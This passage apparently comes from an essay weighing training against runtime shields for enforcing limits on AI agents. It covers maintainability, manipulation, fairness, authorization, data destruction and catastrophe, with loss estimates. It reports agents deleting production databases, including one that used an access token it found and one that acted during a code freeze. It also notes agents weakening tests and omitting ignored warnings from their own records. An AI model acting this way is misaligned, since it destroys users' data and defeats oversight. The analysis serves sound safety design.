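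Judging an agent only by what it could have known is also harder when the agent can mislead its judges. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. If the agent writes the only record of what it read, it can leave out a warning it ignored. The company should therefore log the agent's inputs automatically and check the log after an unexpected bad outcome.

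A shield has an advantage here because it evaluates an action before the action can influence anyone. If an agent proposes to weaken a test, the shield can still compare the new version with the old one. The advantage is smaller if an engineer approves the edits, because months of earlier edits may already have changed what she accepts.

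## Which limits favor training: six cases

The six premises hold much better for some limits than for others, so a company has to choose between training and a shield separately for each limit.

| Limit | When the evidence arrives | Cost of one violation | What should enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep code maintainable | Weeks to months later | Usually hours or days of work | Training, after tests |
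| Do not lead users into choices they will regret | Days to months later, or never | Mostly moderate, sometimes severe | Training |
| Do not treat groups unequally | After many decisions | Small, but it adds up | Both |
| Stay within what the user authorized | Mostly before the action | Trivial to severe | A shield first, then training |
| Do not destroy or disclose irreplaceable data | Often at once, but too late | Severe and permanent | A shield and restricted access |
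| Do not contribute to a rare catastrophe | Too late | Unacceptable | A narrow shield, plus training on invented cases |

### Keep code maintainable

The maintainability limit suits training well. Engineers can trace some problems to an edit by rerunning a later task with and without it. The text of an edit also gives some warning of problems, and the company can usually afford to repair the damage.

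A quick review seems to miss much of the technical debt that agents add. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often duplicate code the codebase already has, and that reviewers react to these changes neutrally or even positively. A developer who later fixes a bug in the original function may overlook the copy. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, found that such debt builds up and then slows development.

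Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence against relying on training. They found no measurable disadvantage when an agent's earlier code passed its tests. When they counted a task as solved only if all earlier tests passed too, the agents' disadvantage grew to 14.0 percentage points. Agents that started from code with failing tests left everything passing in only 1.9% of cases. A shield that runs the tests before accepting an edit would therefore prevent most of the harm.

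But each sequence in the experiment had only three changes, and an agent always did the next task, so the experiment could not detect a mess that takes 300 edits to build up or one that troubles only human engineers. Training still looks like the best way to deal with problems the tests miss, though there may be fewer of them than people expect.

Another alternative is to give the agent feedback while it works. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a plugin that measures the code an agent has just changed and sends the agent a short report before it continues. The agents reworked most of the functions named in the reports without retraining. A company could start using this right away. However, the plugin can only report what it measures, and Patel and colleagues found that many traditional metrics did not explain why agents struggled with agent-written code.

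### Do not lead users into choices they will regret

A chatbot can often detect warning signs before it answers. In a study of Claude conversations, Anthropic found potential for disempowerment in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in almost none about software development. Signs that the user was dependent on the AI or vulnerable also predicted it. It is fairly easy to trace a user's regret to a reply when the user has sent a message that Claude wrote.

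A shield would have trouble using these signs. Out of 1,000 conversations about relationships, about 95 had this potential, but only about 6 showed signs that harm had happened. Even if some regrets never appear in a transcript, blocking all 95 would turn away many people who would have been fine. Someone who asks for a message to an ex-partner usually needs a different kind of help, such as a question about what they hope will happen, and training can teach a chatbot to ask it.

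Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that training will be enough. The company reports that newer Claude models are less sycophantic. Yet among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, and a change in who left ratings could explain it. The company also expects that changing the model won't fully solve the problem, because users often ask Claude to decide for them and accept the answer with little resistance.

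Training would also need verdicts from outside judges, since users who still believe a falsehood don't regret it.

### Do not treat groups unequally

Meta already uses a runtime control for this limit. The US Justice Department sued the company over how its system distributed housing ads, and a 2022 settlement required Meta to correct the problem. Meta's Variance Reduction System measures who has seen an ad, then adjusts bids to make that audience more like the people who could have seen it. This changes the odds of showing an ad but doesn't block it. Meta trained the system offline with reinforcement learning, so the runtime control also depends on training.

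In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, running one ad in each pair with the correction and the other without it. They measured variance, roughly the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. In all 18 pairs that compared racial groups, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it.

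With the correction, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Splitting the budget equally between groups reached more people in every group, so better design could avoid much of the lost reach and added cost.

A runtime control can also target the wrong quantity. Obermeyer (2020) reports an audit of an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their medical costs for the next year. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A shield that checked the cost predictions for bias would have found almost nothing wrong.

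When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. Retraining on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec. In this case, hindsight showed that the model had been trained to predict the wrong thing, and the remedy was to retrain it with a different target.

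Training alone can't keep every short run of decisions balanced. If a system assigns each of 20 ad slots to one of two companies at random, with equal probability, one company will get more than 60% of them about a quarter of the time. A shield can prevent that. Cano and colleagues found that their fairness shields caused less loss when the classifier had already been trained to be fair, which is a good reason to use both.

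Some people will object to the shield on principle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that Meta's system avoids using demographic attributes explicitly in its bids but, if it works, has the same effect as using them. A company that can't accept this has to rely on training with a better target and tolerate some unbalanced periods.

### Stay within what the user authorized

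Waiting for hindsight gains little here because users know what they meant and can usually say so in seconds. In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A shield that refused all changes to the live database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

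Most instructions are vaguer. Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

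Asking the user about every action doesn't solve this. In another test, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A shield should therefore handle routine decisions and refer only unclear cases to the user.

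There is also a strong case for training. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to reduce the misses about consent, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Users often refuse or complain about an action within minutes, and each complaint concerns a particular action. Few limits provide verdicts this quick and traceable. Training on these verdicts could teach the agent to ask before it overwrites anything, but the company should keep the shield because a single mistake can be serious.

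### Do not destroy or disclose irreplaceable data

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives what seems to be the hosting company's account of the same incident. While working on something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. The company, Railway, let people undo deletions made through its dashboard within 48 hours, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the data immediately.

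The OECD records significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the customer's data. Railway also added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay protects customers from every agent, whether or not anyone retrains the agent.

Another owner, Grigorev, responded in much the same way after the Claude Code agent he was using deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club. He set up more backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, none of which changed the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises administrators to set a fixed rule that blocks them before they reach the classifier.

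The Railway incident also provides the best argument for training. The company had safeguards, and the agent went around them. Engineers have to protect each route separately, while an agent that has learned not to use credentials it happens to find would be safer on all of them. This makes training worthwhile, but the company can't depend on it, because a trained agent may still make the mistake once.

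A leak is harder to contain than a deletion because no delay or backup can make a published secret private again. Auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It is safest to keep the most sensitive data where the agent can't reach it.

### Do not contribute to a rare catastrophe

Suppose one action in 10 million would help cause a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon. A company whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for the first such action. Training on real verdicts would have no examples of these actions until one had already helped cause a catastrophe.

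A clean record is also weak evidence. If the true rate were one catastrophe every four months, the company would still have about a 5% chance of a year without any.

The same rarity is a problem for a shield. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on its employees' work, it would block about 40,000 of them for every dangerous action it had a chance to catch. The company could instead check only actions in a few dangerous areas, such as work with pathogens. If these made up one action in 1,000, there would be about 40 false blocks for each dangerous action. Experts could review that many, or even several times as many if the shield made more mistakes in these difficult areas.

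A narrow shield will miss a catastrophe that develops through ordinary-looking steps outside the areas it covers. An agent could still prevent the catastrophe if it recognizes where the steps are leading and refuses to continue. Developers can use invented cases to train agents to do this. The company should use both the shield and this training, and limit what the agent can do.

### Adding up a year of losses

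When violations are frequent and each causes about the same loss, a company can compare training and a shield by adding up the losses. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 edits a day are violations. If each violation causes one unit of loss, the total with no enforcement is 7,300 units a year.

Suppose the corrected model arrives after 37 days and then commits 20% as many violations as before, or four a day. With training alone, the year's loss is

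37 × 20 + 328 × 4 = 2,052

The earlier shield misses 40% of violations, which leaves 2,920. Training and the shield would leave the same number if the shield's miss rate were 2,052 ÷ 7,300, or about 28%. If the company uses both and their errors are independent, the shield misses 40% of the 2,052 violations that remain after training, or about 821.

It may be hard to tell whether a shield's miss rate is above or below 28%. The 17% miss rate for auto mode came from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. That test also used actions whose danger was visible in advance, and a shield would probably miss a larger share of maintainability problems.

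The result also depends on how long the corrected model takes to arrive. If it took six months, the first-year total for training would be about 4,388 units, and the break-even miss rate would rise to 60%. The shield that misses 40% would then be ahead of training for about two years. A company that chooses training because it is easier to maintain therefore has to wait for training to pull ahead or get verdicts faster.

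False blocks make the shield look worse. This table assumes that it wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable edits:

| Method | Violations | False blocks | Loss if a false block costs 0.02 | Loss if a false block costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,052 | 0 | 2,052 | 2,052 |
| Shield | 2,920 | 17,885 | 3,278 | 4,709 |
| Both | 821 | 18,147 | 1,184 | 2,636 |

If a false block causes a tenth as much loss as a violation, adding the shield to training makes the company worse off. The shield is worth adding only if a false block causes a loss of less than about 0.07 units. It is most useful before the corrected model arrives. After that, there are fewer violations to catch, and the number of false blocks per violation stopped rises from about 4 to about 21. The company might then set the shield to block only the riskiest edits.

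The total of 821 is probably too low, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A policy and a shield that learn from the same verdicts and see the same information will tend to miss the same violations. If the shield catches 60% of violations before the corrected model arrives but only 20% of the subtler ones that remain afterward, the total is about 1,346. If it catches none of the subtler ones, the total is 1,608.

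In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the testers' errors overlapped with a classifier's in this way. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, but they caught only 6. The corrected model might also leave more than 20% of violations in place, because the edits that the shield blocks produce no outcomes for the model to learn from.

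A company cannot decide from these totals whether to accept a harm that must not happen even once. Suppose one violation in 10,000 would destroy the company. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 19% with 2,052 violations and about 8% with 821. The 740 violations before the first corrected model carry a 7% chance by themselves, and the correction would come too late to prevent a disaster among them.
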